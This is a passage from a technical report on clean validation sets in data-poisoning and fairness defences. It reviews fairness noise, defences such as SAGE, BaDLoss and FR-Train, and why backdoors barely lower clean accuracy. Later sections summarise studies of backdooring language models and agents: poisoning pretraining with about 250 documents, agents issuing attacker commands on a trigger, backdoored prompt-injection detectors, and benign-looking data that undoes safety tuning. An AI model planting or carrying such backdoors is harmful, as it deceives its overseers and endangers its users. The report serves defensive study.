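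where *m* is the number of constraints, ε is the precision of the search and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The complexity of the model does not appear, which is the advantage of a separate validation set. But *B*, the range of values that one example can contribute, depends on how rare the group's positives are. In the example, 5% of the validation set are positives from the smaller group, so each can contribute up to 1/0.05 = 20. If they were half as common, *B* would double and the same guarantee would need four times as many examples.

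A later comparison, in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023), was less favourable to splitting the data. On Adult with equal positive rates, splitting only marginally improved how often the final model met the limit, and it made error rates more variable. The two results are compatible, because a model tuned to sit exactly at the limit may exceed it by very little on average and still exceed it about half the time. The paper's own method adds a safety margin so that the user can choose the probability of meeting the limit, and in the tests it achieved the chosen probabilities, which ranged from 60% to 95%.

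### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to collect data on more people from the smaller group. If the team adds 500 of them to its set of 1,000, it should gain about 125 positives. The gap's standard error then falls from 7.5 to 4.7 points, and the fair model's average penalty falls from 6.8 to 2.0 points. Adding 500 people at random would reduce the standard error only to 6.1 points. If the team adds people only from the smaller group, it must weight the two groups by their true shares when it computes accuracy. Synthetic people cannot replace real ones here, because they add no independent evidence about how the model treats the group. Ma and colleagues add synthetic examples to the training data, but they judge the resulting models on real validation data.

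Another option is to replace the measured gap with a confidence bound. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and Bonchi (2025) call comparing a single estimate with a threshold "statistically brittle". They use a standard test based on the normal distribution for large groups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones. The Bayesian estimate combines the data with a prior assumption and gives usable intervals at any sample size. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents the same framework as a way to avoid false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones.

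A team that uses a bound must decide whether to penalise a model when it is uncertain whether the gap exceeds the tolerance. If RFC penalised only gaps that were above the 5-point tolerance with 95% confidence, the measured gap in the example would have to exceed 17 points to be penalised. A true gap of 15 points would go unpenalised about 60% of the time. If RFC instead required 95% confidence that the gap was within the tolerance, no model could pass, since even a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of 12 points.

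Pooling reduces noise by using data from other groups. The simplest form merges small groups, which hides any unfairness to one of them. A milder form pulls each group's measured rate towards the overall rate, most strongly for small groups. If true rates typically differ between groups by about 5 points, a group with 50 positives should keep only about a third of its measured distance from the overall rate. This shrinks a chance gap of 10 points to 3.4, but it also shrinks a real gap of 15 points to about 5, so the method is most likely to overlook unfairness to the smallest groups.

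The team could also stop combining accuracy and fairness into one score. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) recommends looking at how the two vary together. Its procedure draws many resamples of the data and splits each into training and validation parts. For each split, it repeatedly resamples the training part, fits a model, and records the model's accuracy and unfairness on the validation part. This gives a cloud of points for each method, which the team can judge by eye or with a loss that punishes too much unfairness more heavily than too little. With 20 outer and 20 inner resamples, the procedure takes 400 trainings per candidate, or 3,200 for one round of RFC on Adult. It also gives the analyst more results to react to, which can lead to over-fitting.

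Separating the fairness gap from accuracy does not make the gap less noisy, so the selection rule still matters. Ma and colleagues minimise the measured gap among options that are accurate enough. With only 50 positives in the smaller group, the choice would then depend on the noisiest measurement. The team would do better to rank removals by accuracy and change the order for fairness only when the difference between two models' gaps is at least twice its standard error. With 4% disagreement between the models, this threshold is about 6 points. The check would catch a removal that widened the gap by 9 points about four times in five, and most chance differences would not change the order.

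## How small can the clean set be, in theory and in experiments?

One published defence works with only 22 verified examples, and in theory about a dozen can be enough to pick a good answer from a short list. But these tasks are easier than RFC's, because neither requires detecting a one-point difference in accuracy, which takes thousands of examples.

### The sizes that defences use

Some defences use clean examples as a reference. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) proposes BaDLoss, which mixes 250 clean examples into the training data and records how the loss on every example changes during training. It then removes the 40% of training examples whose loss curves lie farthest from those of the 250 clean examples. Against seven simultaneous backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, BaDLoss cut the average attack success rate to 8%, compared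 with 64% for other defences. Only about 8% of the data was poisoned, so at least four in five of the removed examples were clean. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) also uses a clean set as a reference, but during training.

Other defences repair a model that has already learned a backdoor. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign clean images to one label, then retrains the model to ignore it. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) introduced I-BAU, which looks for a single change to clean images that makes the model misclassify as many of them as possible, adjusts the model to resist that change, and repeats both steps.

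A clean set can also help train a detector. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) trains a frequency-based detector to tell clean images from copies with added blocks, noise or shadows. The detector measures how abruptly the pixels vary, because many triggers leave unnatural fine detail. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to recognise what trusted data look like.

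| Defence | Job of the clean examples | Number used |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Reference | 20, plus 2 known poisoned examples |
| BaDLoss | Reference | 250 |
| FR-Train | Reference during training | 5% or 10% of the training data |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Guide the weights | 1,000 in its own tests with wrong labels, 100 in Zeng and colleagues' |
| Frequency-based detector | Train a detector | 50,000 in its main CIFAR-10 test, 100 in Zeng and colleagues' |
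| Neural Cleanse | Repair a model | 1,000 in Zeng and colleagues' tests |
| I-BAU | Repair a model | 5,000 in its main CIFAR-10 tests, 1,000 in Zeng and colleagues' |
| De-Pois | Train a detector | 20% of the training data (10,000 for CIFAR-10) |

For their own tests, Zeng and colleagues chose clean sets of 100 examples for Meta-Weight-Net and the frequency-based detector, and 1,000 for Neural Cleanse and I-BAU. Han and colleagues list these sizes as if the defences required them. The sets of 100 worked in those tests. With 100 clean images, Meta-Weight-Net raised accuracy from 70% to 91% when 20% of the labels were wrong.

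RFC uses its clean examples to choose between retrained models. None of the defences in the table does this, so the sizes of their clean sets are weak evidence of how many clean examples RFC needs.

### What gets worse as the set shrinks

De-Pois trains a generator to produce synthetic examples that resemble the trusted ones, and generates them until it has as many examples as the original training set. It then trains a second network to score how genuine an example looks, and flags training examples that score well below the synthetic ones.

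When the trusted share fell from 5% of the training data to 0.5%, accuracy at telling poisoned examples from clean ones fell from about 0.9 to 0.7, averaged over three datasets, though the paper's results table puts accuracy at 5% nearer 0.83. The number of examples in a given share varies widely between datasets. A share of 0.5% is 250 images for CIFAR-10, about five houses for a dataset of house prices, and three examples for the smallest dataset. A generator would be expected to learn little from three examples. Raising the share from 5% to 30% increased average accuracy only from 0.83 to 0.90.

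I-BAU and Neural Cleanse fail in different ways when clean data are scarce. The table shows accuracy, then attack success rate, for one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10.

| Clean images | I-BAU | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.9% / 100% | 84.9% / 100% |
| 2,500 | 82.2% / 7.0% | 78.4% / 6.5% |
| 500 | 80.1% / 5.2% | 78.2% / 25.7% |
| 100 | 76.9% / 4.0% | 84.1% / 99.9% |

With 100 images, I-BAU still removes the backdoor, but the model loses eight points of accuracy, probably because the repair over-fits those images. Neural Cleanse barely changes the model and doesn't remove the backdoor. Its search may have found equally small patterns for harmless labels, so the real trigger no longer stood out. A team that checked only accuracy would prefer the Neural Cleanse result.

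A small clean set can be enough to adapt a defence trained on plentiful data from elsewhere. A frequency-based detector trained on CIFAR-10 was about 68% accurate on traffic signs. Fine-tuning it with 100 clean traffic-sign images raised its accuracy to about 90% or more for six of seven triggers. For the seventh, which blends a faint second picture into the image, the share of triggered images it caught fell from 96% to 46%.

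### FR-Train and its smaller sets

FR-Train trains a classifier together with two other networks, called discriminators. One discriminator tries to guess a person's group from the classifier's prediction. The other tries to tell training examples that carry the classifier's predicted labels from clean examples that carry their true labels. The classifier minimises

$$L_1 + \lambda_1 L_2 + \lambda_2 L_3$$

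where $L_1$ is its ordinary loss on the training labels, and $L_2$ and $L_3$ measure how well the two discriminators succeed. If poisoned labels mislead the classifier, its predictions will not fit the inputs in the way that clean labels do, and the second discriminator can learn to notice. The classifier therefore has a reason to make predictions that look like clean labels. The second discriminator's outputs also serve as weights on the training examples.

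This works only if the clean set contains a similar mix of people to the training data. Otherwise, the discriminator could tell the two apart from the inputs alone, and the classifier cannot change the inputs.

Roh and colleagues tested FR-Train by flipping 10% of the training labels, all in one group and chosen to reduce accuracy as much as possible. Their first dataset had 2,000 synthetic examples, so a clean set equal to 10% of the training data had at most 200. With this set, FR-Train's accuracy was 0.814 on poisoned data and 0.807 on clean data. A clean set half that size was also enough.

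A clean set of 0.1%, at most two examples, made training worse. Lowering λ₂ from 0.4 to 0.1 avoided the harm by making the classifier depend less on those examples. Ren and colleagues' reweighting method has no such setting, and its accuracy fell from 0.869 with the 10% set to 0.714 with the 0.1% set, while logistic regression with no defence reached 0.819.

Setting λ₂ to zero makes FR-Train run without a clean set. Its accuracy on poisoned COMPAS data was then 0.580, compared with 0.670 with a clean set of at most 360 people. Even logistic regression reached 0.631, although it treated the groups much less equally. These results do not support Roh and colleagues' claim that FR-Train can be adjusted to keep reasonable accuracy without a clean set.

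### How SAGE uses 22 verified examples

SAGE needs so few examples because it does not train anything on them. Han and colleagues first train a network on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of labelled pictures, so that pictures with the same label end up close together in its output. They then use this fixed network to compare each suspect example with a verified set *G*. For CIFAR-10, *G* contains two clean pictures from each of the ten classes and two known poisoned ones. The score of example *i* is

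$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between examples *i* and *j*, at most 1, and $g_j$ is 1 if the verified example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The scale τ determines how strongly the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes an example if its score is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13, one of the values that Han and colleagues report. A clean picture of a ship might have a similarity of 0.7 to the two verified clean ships, 0.6 to two poisoned ships and 0.1 to everything else. Its score would be 0.21, so SAGE would keep it. If the 20 clean examples included no ships, the same picture would score 0.99, and SAGE would remove it along with many other clean ships. The score would rise because the poisoned ships would be the only ships to compare it with.

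Experiments with SAGE show this effect. It wrongly removed roughly 180 to 220 clean pictures when its clean examples were balanced across classes, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn at random. The main results imply a higher figure for balanced classes, 270 to 505, but that is still far below 1,500. With random draws, SAGE also needed about five known poisoned examples to find as many poisons as it found with two when the draws were balanced. Han and colleagues conclude that the spread of clean examples across classes matters more than their number. The comparison is strong evidence that balance matters, but it varies the number of known poisoned examples, so it is weaker evidence about the number of clean ones. De-Pois also did worse when its trusted set lacked some classes.

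SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures in tests against three clean-label attacks without triggers, and removed no more than 2% of the training data. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. EPIC, a defence that uses no verified examples, matched that 5% success rate in one setting but removed about 20,000 pictures, while SAGE removed 900.

SAGE was less effective against backdoors:

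| Attack | Success without defence | Success with SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% |

On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned pictures, but this still reduced the attack's successes from six in 20 trials to two. A class-balanced set for 200 classes needs at least 200 clean examples, so the figure of 22 applies only to problems with about ten classes.

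The figure also excludes the data used to train the network that measures similarity and the work of finding the two poisoned examples. The network learned from 50,000 CIFAR-100 pictures, which SAGE assumes are clean. If 500 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned, an inspector who checks at random must examine about 200 to come across two, and must then recognise them as poisoned.

### Choosing from a short list when most data are bad

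Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study a much worse case, where only a fraction α of the data is good and the rest can be anything. They use the term *semi-verified learning* for learning from such data with the help of a few verified examples.

The simplest task is to estimate the average of the good data. If α is 10%, an attacker can fill the other 90% with nine false populations, each as consistent as the real one. No method could tell from the data alone which population is real. It may still be possible to produce a list of about ten averages, one of which is close to the truth. In outline, their method works as follows:

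1. Give every data point its own estimate of the average. Choose the estimates together, so that each fits its own point but the whole collection is not too spread out.
2. For each point, check whether a combination of many other points' estimates would fit it almost as well. A good point should pass, because there are many other good points. Reduce the weight of points that fail, and repeat both steps.
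3. Group the remaining estimates into clusters and put the centre of each large cluster on the list. Each cluster must contain a substantial part of the αn good points' number, so there is room for only about 1/α clusters.

We need the verified examples only to choose from this list. Suppose the good data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. One candidate, *a*, lies within a distance *r* of the true average, and another, *b*, lies at least 2(*r* + σ) from *a*. We project the average of *k* verified examples onto the line through *a* and *b* and choose the nearer candidate. The standard error of this average along the line is at most σ/√*k*, however many dimensions the data have. We would choose *b* only if the average were off by at least σ along the line. If the good data are Gaussian, the probability of such an error is at most $e^{-k/2}$.

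With *m* candidates on the list, *a* must beat up to *m* − 1 distant rivals. By the union bound, it beats them all with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$k \ge 2\ln\frac{m-1}{\delta}$$

For 95% confidence, 11 verified examples are enough for a list of ten, and 16 are enough for a list of 100.

This small number of examples is enough because they only have to rule out answers that are badly wrong. Other candidates closer to *a* than 2(*r* + σ) may still be chosen. RFC's candidates usually differ by much less than this kind of guarantee can distinguish, since they lead to models that agree on almost every example.

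The list's accuracy is also limited, because its best candidate is guaranteed to lie only within about σ/√α of the truth, ignoring constants and logarithms. The team could instead ignore the untrusted data and average its *k* verified examples, with a typical error of about $\sigma\sqrt{d/k}$ in *d* dimensions. This error is smaller than the list's guaranteed error once *k* exceeds roughly α*d*. If 10% of the data are good, that threshold is two examples in 20 dimensions and 10,000 in 100,000 dimensions. The untrusted data are therefore most useful when the quantity being estimated has many dimensions and verified examples are few.

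A team that suspects only a few tampered examples is much better off than this theory assumes, because most of its data are good.

### Should the clean examples be used for training?

If a few hundred clean examples are enough to train a good model, there may be no need to clean the other 50,000. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studied language models trained on labels from imperfect automatic sources. It found that elaborate methods for coping with wrong labels depended on clean validation examples, and that training directly on those examples used them more efficiently. Even with five clean examples per class, the elaborate methods lost most of their advantage.

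Roh and colleagues trained three existing fairness methods on the clean set alone and reached the opposite conclusion, that it was too small. The table gives accuracy first, then fairness, measured here as the ratio between the two sexes' positive rates.

| Method and training data | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Constraints, poisoned data | 0.612 / 0.794 | 0.801 / 0.741 |
| Fairness Constraints, clean set alone | 0.647 / 0.796 | 0.756 / 0.761 |
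| Label Bias Correction, poisoned data | 0.671 / 0.838 | 0.792 / 0.760 |
| Label Bias Correction, clean set alone | 0.647 / 0.796 | 0.799 / 0.795 |
| Adversarial Debiasing, poisoned data | 0.570 / 0.813 | 0.563 / 0.755 |
| Adversarial Debiasing, clean set alone | 0.646 / 0.762 | 0.693 / 0.682 |
| FR-Train, both | 0.670 / 0.846 | 0.809 / 0.847 |
| FR-Train, both, average of ten runs | 0.653 / 0.827 | 0.796 / 0.871 |

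Training on the clean set alone was more accurate than training on the poisoned data in four of the six comparisons. It was consistently worse only when compared with training on the full, unpoisoned data, which a defender does not have. FR-Train does better than all the clean-set models in the main results. Averaged over ten runs, it is almost the same as the best clean-set model in accuracy but still clearly fairer. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

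How much a model must learn from the clean examples probably explains much of the remaining difference. A pretrained language model already represents text well, so a few examples per class can be enough to teach it a task. The models in FR-Train are small, and a few hundred examples give them most of the performance they can reach. A large image network trained from scratch needs far more. Shu and colleagues found that a network trained only on their 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images did clearly worse than Meta-Weight-Net, which uses those images to learn how to weight the training examples. With 40% of the training labels replaced at random, Meta-Weight-Net reached 89.3% accuracy, while training on all the data and then fine-tuning on the 1,000 images reached 80.5%. When all the training labels were correct, fine-tuning was better, at 95.7% against 94.5%.

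Poisoning is another reason to consider training on clean data alone. A model trained only on clean examples has no backdoor, but fine-tuning a poisoned model on clean examples may not remove its backdoor. In the I-BAU experiments, fine-pruning used 5,000 clean images to disable parts of the network that clean inputs rarely activate and then fine-tune the rest. The attack still succeeded at least about 90% of the time for six of seven triggers.

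The team with 300 trusted images can test this option with little effort. It could take a pretrained model from a source it trusts, fine-tune it on those images, and measure its accuracy with the same five-part split used to test a whole defence. If the model is as accurate as one trained on the cleaned 50,000, the team can do without the untrusted data.

### Small trusted sets for language-model data

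Developers of language models also use small trusted sets to select fine-tuning data. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) ranked training examples by how closely their gradients matched those of a few examples of the desired task, much as Ren and colleagues' method does. It used 285 examples for a broad exam, five for each of 57 subjects, and only nine for a question-answering test, one for each language. Training on the top-ranked 5% of the data often worked better than training on all of it.

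This does not show that nine examples are enough to find poison. LESS can discard many good examples without much harm, because it only needs to find a useful 5% of the data. A defence against poisoning has to find nearly all the harmful examples, which may be few and may have gradients that look useful for the desired task.

Known harmful examples can help here, as they do in SAGE. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched ordinary fine-tuning data for examples that resembled harmful ones and differed from safe ones. Fine-tuning the chat model Llama 2 on 100 selected examples made it comply with more than 70% of the harmful requests tested, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples. The selected examples looked harmless, so a reviewer reading them one by one would probably have approved them.

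## What does a clean validation set fail to detect?

A model can contain a backdoor that works almost every time and still score as well as a model without one on any number of clean examples, because none of them contains the trigger. A clean validation set also doesn't show when removing training data makes the model worse on kinds of input that the set lacks.

### Why accuracy barely changes

Adding clean examples makes the measured accuracy more precise, but a backdoor barely changes the true accuracy on clean inputs. A targeted attack is just as hard to detect. Even if the attacker's chosen input were among 10,000 validation examples, the wrong answer would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

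Poisoned examples do affect a model's other answers slightly. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, calculated how much, assuming that the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum on clean data. If poisoned examples make up a small share ε of the training data, they move the model's parameters away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε. The loss is flat at its minimum, so the damage on clean data grows only with the square of ε:

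$$\Delta \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} G H^{-1} g$$

Here *g* is the difference between the poisoned and clean gradients at the minimum, and *H* and *G* describe how sharply the training loss and the validation loss curve there. Reducing the poison from 1% to 0.1% of the data cuts the damage to validation loss a hundredfold. But on inputs that carry the trigger, the clean model is not at a minimum of the attacker's loss, so the same change in the model helps the attacker in proportion to ε. When poison is rare, this gain is much larger than the drop in clean accuracy.

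The square law is only a rough guide to real training. In Halder and colleagues' own language-model runs, the damage followed a power law whose exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They did not measure attack success.

### Accuracy with and without poison

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, did measure both. Lelle fine-tuned a language model to flag prompt injections, which are instructions slipped into a text to hijack an AI system. The training data combined 546 clean examples with poisoned ones. Each poisoned example was an injection with a trigger phrase in front and the label "benign".

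| Poisoned examples | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 100% |

Deleting all 25 poisoned examples would stop the attack completely and leave accuracy unchanged. Each row is a single run on 116 test examples, so one answer changes a score by 0.9 points. But Lelle also trained 30 models with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Over that range, average attack success rose from 31% to 94%, while average accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% with no clear trend.

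Judging defences by accuracy can also lead to choosing the wrong one. In the CIFAR-10 test with seven simultaneous backdoor attacks, Alex and colleagues compared BaDLoss with other defences, including Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures. Activation Clustering splits each class in two by the network's internal activity and deletes the smaller part if it looks like a separate cluster. Spectral Signatures deletes the 15% of examples that lie farthest along the main direction of spread in that activity, much as RFC does with the inputs themselves.

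| Defence | Clean accuracy | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 91.8% | 83% |
| None | 91.8% | 81% |
| Spectral Signatures | 90.8% | 46% |
| BaDLoss | 88.4% | 8% |

A team that chose a defence by accuracy would pick Activation Clustering, which on average did not weaken the attacks, and reject the only defence in this comparison that stopped most of them.

### A good removal that scores worse

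Suppose 500 of the team's 50,000 training images contain a backdoor trigger. A candidate removal would delete all 500, along with 495 useful images (1% of the useful data). Suppose the backdoored images don't affect clean accuracy, and the model's error rate falls with the square root of the number of useful images.

| | Delete nothing | Delete the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored images left | 500 | 0 |
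| Useful images left | 49,500 | 49,005 |
| True accuracy on clean inputs | 92.00% | 91.96% |
| Attack success rate | 95% | about 0% |

Deleting nothing gives 0.04 points higher accuracy. With a disagreement rate of 4%, it would score higher about 58% of the time on 10,000 validation images and about 98% of the time on a million. A larger clean set therefore makes the team more likely to keep the backdoor.

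The safeguards against over-fitting make this worse, because a rule that accepts a removal only when it brings a clear improvement would reject this one almost every time.

The loss of accuracy can be larger in practice. When Han and colleagues tested SAGE against one targeted attack, it deleted all 500 poisoned images and about 350 clean ones. Attack success fell from 100% to 0%, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.7%. Many of the deleted clean images probably came from the same class as the poisoned ones, which would lower accuracy more than losing images at random.

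RFC must always delete something, but a candidate containing backdoored examples would have no advantage over the others. RFC is meant to stop F-Attack, whose damage does show up on a clean set.

### Language models and the 250 documents

An attack on a language model can succeed even when the poison is a very small share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

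Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German at least 80% of the time when a trigger appeared, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Souly and colleagues taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters the same language switch, then tested it on eight standard benchmarks. Its scores differed from the original model's by at most one point, and by 0.04 points on average. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,000 examples, of which 100 taught it to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The poisoned model scored 75%, 54% and 69% on three benchmarks, while a model fine-tuned without poison scored 50%, 41% and 58%. Those scores would have made deleting the poison look harmful. The gap is weak evidence that poison helps, because the test compared one model of each kind on 100 questions per benchmark.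 Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model scored higher because its training set was more varied.

Later work has extended this to models that act on a user's computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts containing a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model of the same size.

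Other studies found the same pattern in fine-tuning. *PoisonForge* (2026) found that ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, produced an average attack success rate of 38.8% across 12 models, which otherwise behaved normally. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on reasoning models succeeded over 80% of the time when 2% of the training data was poisoned, and benchmark scores held up.

However, 250 documents are not always enough. When Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents with a rare string as the trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Success also depends on training settings. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compared 36 pairs of models that differed only in learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and all 16 successful attacks were on models trained at the higher rate. Getting documents into a training corpus is also harder than writing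 them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text posted in web comments has a 0.13% chance of being included, so an attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents.

Evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated the language switch by training the model to answer German questions in English. Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived ordinary clean training, which did not target the planted behaviour. A defender who does not know what the attacker planted is closer to the situation Hu and colleagues tested.

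### When the validation set does not match real use

A validation set can also mislead when nobody has attacked anything. Suppose group *g* makes up a share $v_g$ of the validation set and $u_g$ of the inputs met in use, and the model's accuracy on it is $a_g$. Then

$$\text{accuracy in use} - \text{validation accuracy} = \sum_g (u_g - v_g)\,a_g$$

If the team took all its validation photographs in daylight, night-time pictures have a $v_g$ of zero, so accuracy on them has no effect on the score. Suppose night-time pictures make up 20% of the pictures in use. Deleting all of them from the training set might raise daylight accuracy from 90% to 91% and lower night-time accuracy from 80% to 50%. The validation score would rise by one point while accuracy in use fell from 88% to 82.8%. Collecting more daylight pictures for validation would only make the team more confident in deleting the night-time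 ones.

A fairness penalty does not help a group that is missing from the validation set, because RFC could not compute a true positive rate for it. The same problem arises when data changes over time. A malware validation set from two years ago contains no recent kinds of malware, so a team could delete every training example of them without lowering the score.

*The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) measured how often a mismatch between validation and use changes a decision, though the decision was which classifier to use, not which data to keep. The training data were complete, and the share of missing values was the same in validation and in use, so only the pattern of the gaps differed. This changed the chosen classifier in about a third of cases. Of the changed choices, 58.3% were worse and 37.3% were better, or about one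 in five and one in eight of all cases. This mismatch was mild, and a group missing from the validation set could do much more harm.

The closest evidence about the value of training data comes from Shen and colleagues, who added noise to validation inputs. The noise shrank the Shapley values. It also left fewer training examples with a positive value, because it changed which training examples lay closest to each validation input. A team that deletes every training example without a positive value would therefore delete more data if its validation images came from a poor camera. Shen and colleagues can largely correct the shift, but only by using values computed on the noise-free validation set, which such a team would not have.

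*Data Distribution Valuation* (2024) compares each data source with a mixture of all the sources instead of with one chosen validation set. This method did better than four leading methods in three of four classification tests. However, it can't detect a gap that every source shares, such as a lack of night-time pictures, because the mixture has the same gap.

### Using the clean set as a reference

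BaDLoss compares training examples with its clean set instead of measuring whether removing them improves accuracy, so it can find backdoored examples that don't reduce clean accuracy. SAGE can also find them, as long as the hidden poison resembles the few poisoned examples the team already has.

BaDLoss assumes that the model learns poisoned examples noticeably faster or slower than clean ones. Alex and colleagues point out that an informed attacker could choose the trigger and the amount of poison so that this assumption fails. One of their attacks was harder to learn than clean data when there was little poison and easier when there was a lot, so an amount in between might make it about as hard to learn as clean data. Even without such tuning, an attack that added faint stripes to correctly labelled pictures succeeded 34% of the time after cleaning with BaDLoss.

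A mismatch between the clean set and the training data can do more harm when a defence uses the clean set as a reference for what normal examples look like. If the clean set has only daylight pictures, such a defence may treat night-time pictures as suspicious and delete them, whereas a defence that measures accuracy on the clean set would have no strong reason to. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may delete too much from minority classes, because the loss on rare examples is less stable.

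### Testing for suspected behaviour

A team can also test for the behaviour it fears, for example by adding possible triggers to clean inputs and counting how many answers change. In the example with 500 backdoored images, subtracting just one point of accuracy for every 100 points of attack success would reverse the decision, if the tests included the real trigger or something close to it.

Lelle tried this on 34 LoRA adapters, small add-ons that customise a language model. He put various phrases in front of injections and checked whether any one phrase fooled the model unusually often, or whether the average rate across phrases was high. The test separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when some phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms.

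However, it is hard to guess what counts as similar. A model trained to respond to a citation of one internet standard (an RFC) also responded to citations of other RFCs 96% of the time, but to citations of other standards bodies only 17% of the time. For a different trigger, looking for a phrase that stood out failed entirely.

Lelle's other detector examines the adapter's weights and doesn't require guessing the trigger. It was perfect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but did little better than chance on a 7-billion-parameter one, so the team needs clean and poisoned adapters for the same model to calibrate it.

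### Reporting attack success and data removed

Researchers who plant an attack themselves can report both its success rate and the model's accuracy, and neither number is enough alone. On CIFAR-10, a frequency-based defence cut average attack success to 29%, lower than Spectral Signatures did, but it deleted so much data that accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among the ten classes.

A reported attack success rate is useful to a team only if the attack it faces resembles the ones in the experiment. The seven attacks succeeded against Spectral Signatures 22% of the time on average when Alex and colleagues ran them separately, but 46% when they ran them together. On a traffic-sign dataset, an attack that changed a single pixel worked 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time alongside others, possibly because another attack had trained the network to respond to the same corner of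 the image.

The amount of data removed is the one extra number that a team can always report, since counting deletions requires no knowledge of the attack. It distinguishes defences that stop an attack equally well but remove different amounts of data, as SAGE and EPIC did in one test. A team could also use a reference-based defence to select examples for removal, and use the clean validation set only to reject removals that lower accuracy by more than, say, one point. This would allow the removal of the 500 backdoored images. It still assumes that the defence can identify the poisoned examples as unusual, and that the validation set includes every kind of input on which the team must maintain accuracy.

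## What happens when some validation labels are wrong by accident?

Random label errors make two removals harder to tell apart, but the better one still has the higher expected accuracy. If the errors are concentrated in one class, or on inputs that confuse both annotators and models, the worse removal can score higher, and a larger validation set does not fix this.

### How common are wrong labels?

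Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten standard test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged examples whose label looked improbable to a trained model, and five crowd workers judged each flagged example. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings.

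The estimated error rate for the ImageNet validation set was 6%. It rose to nearly 20% when experts also reviewed images that the algorithm had not flagged. However, more than half of the unflagged images counted as errors showed both the labelled object and another one. The experts' results imply an error rate of about 9% if such images are excluded.

Newer audits find similar rates. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a project that relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, drawing a box around each object. Guo (2026) uses these annotations in *Hard or Mislabeled?* to calculate that 11.1% of the original labels match nothing in the picture. An earlier relabelling gave 15.7%. For 14% of the images, the two relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right, so corrected labels are not perfectly clean either.

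*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels in a collection of scanned documents were wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited 8,552 test pairs from a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. It flagged 450 pairs and used three language models to check them. One model confirmed 191 errors, but all three agreed on only 38. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that new benchmarks often copy labels from existing ones, so old errors can spread.

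At ImageNet's error rate of 11.1%, about 33 of the team's 300 trusted images would have wrong labels. A team that labels its own photographs carefully should make fewer mistakes, but will probably still make some.

### Errors that occur at random

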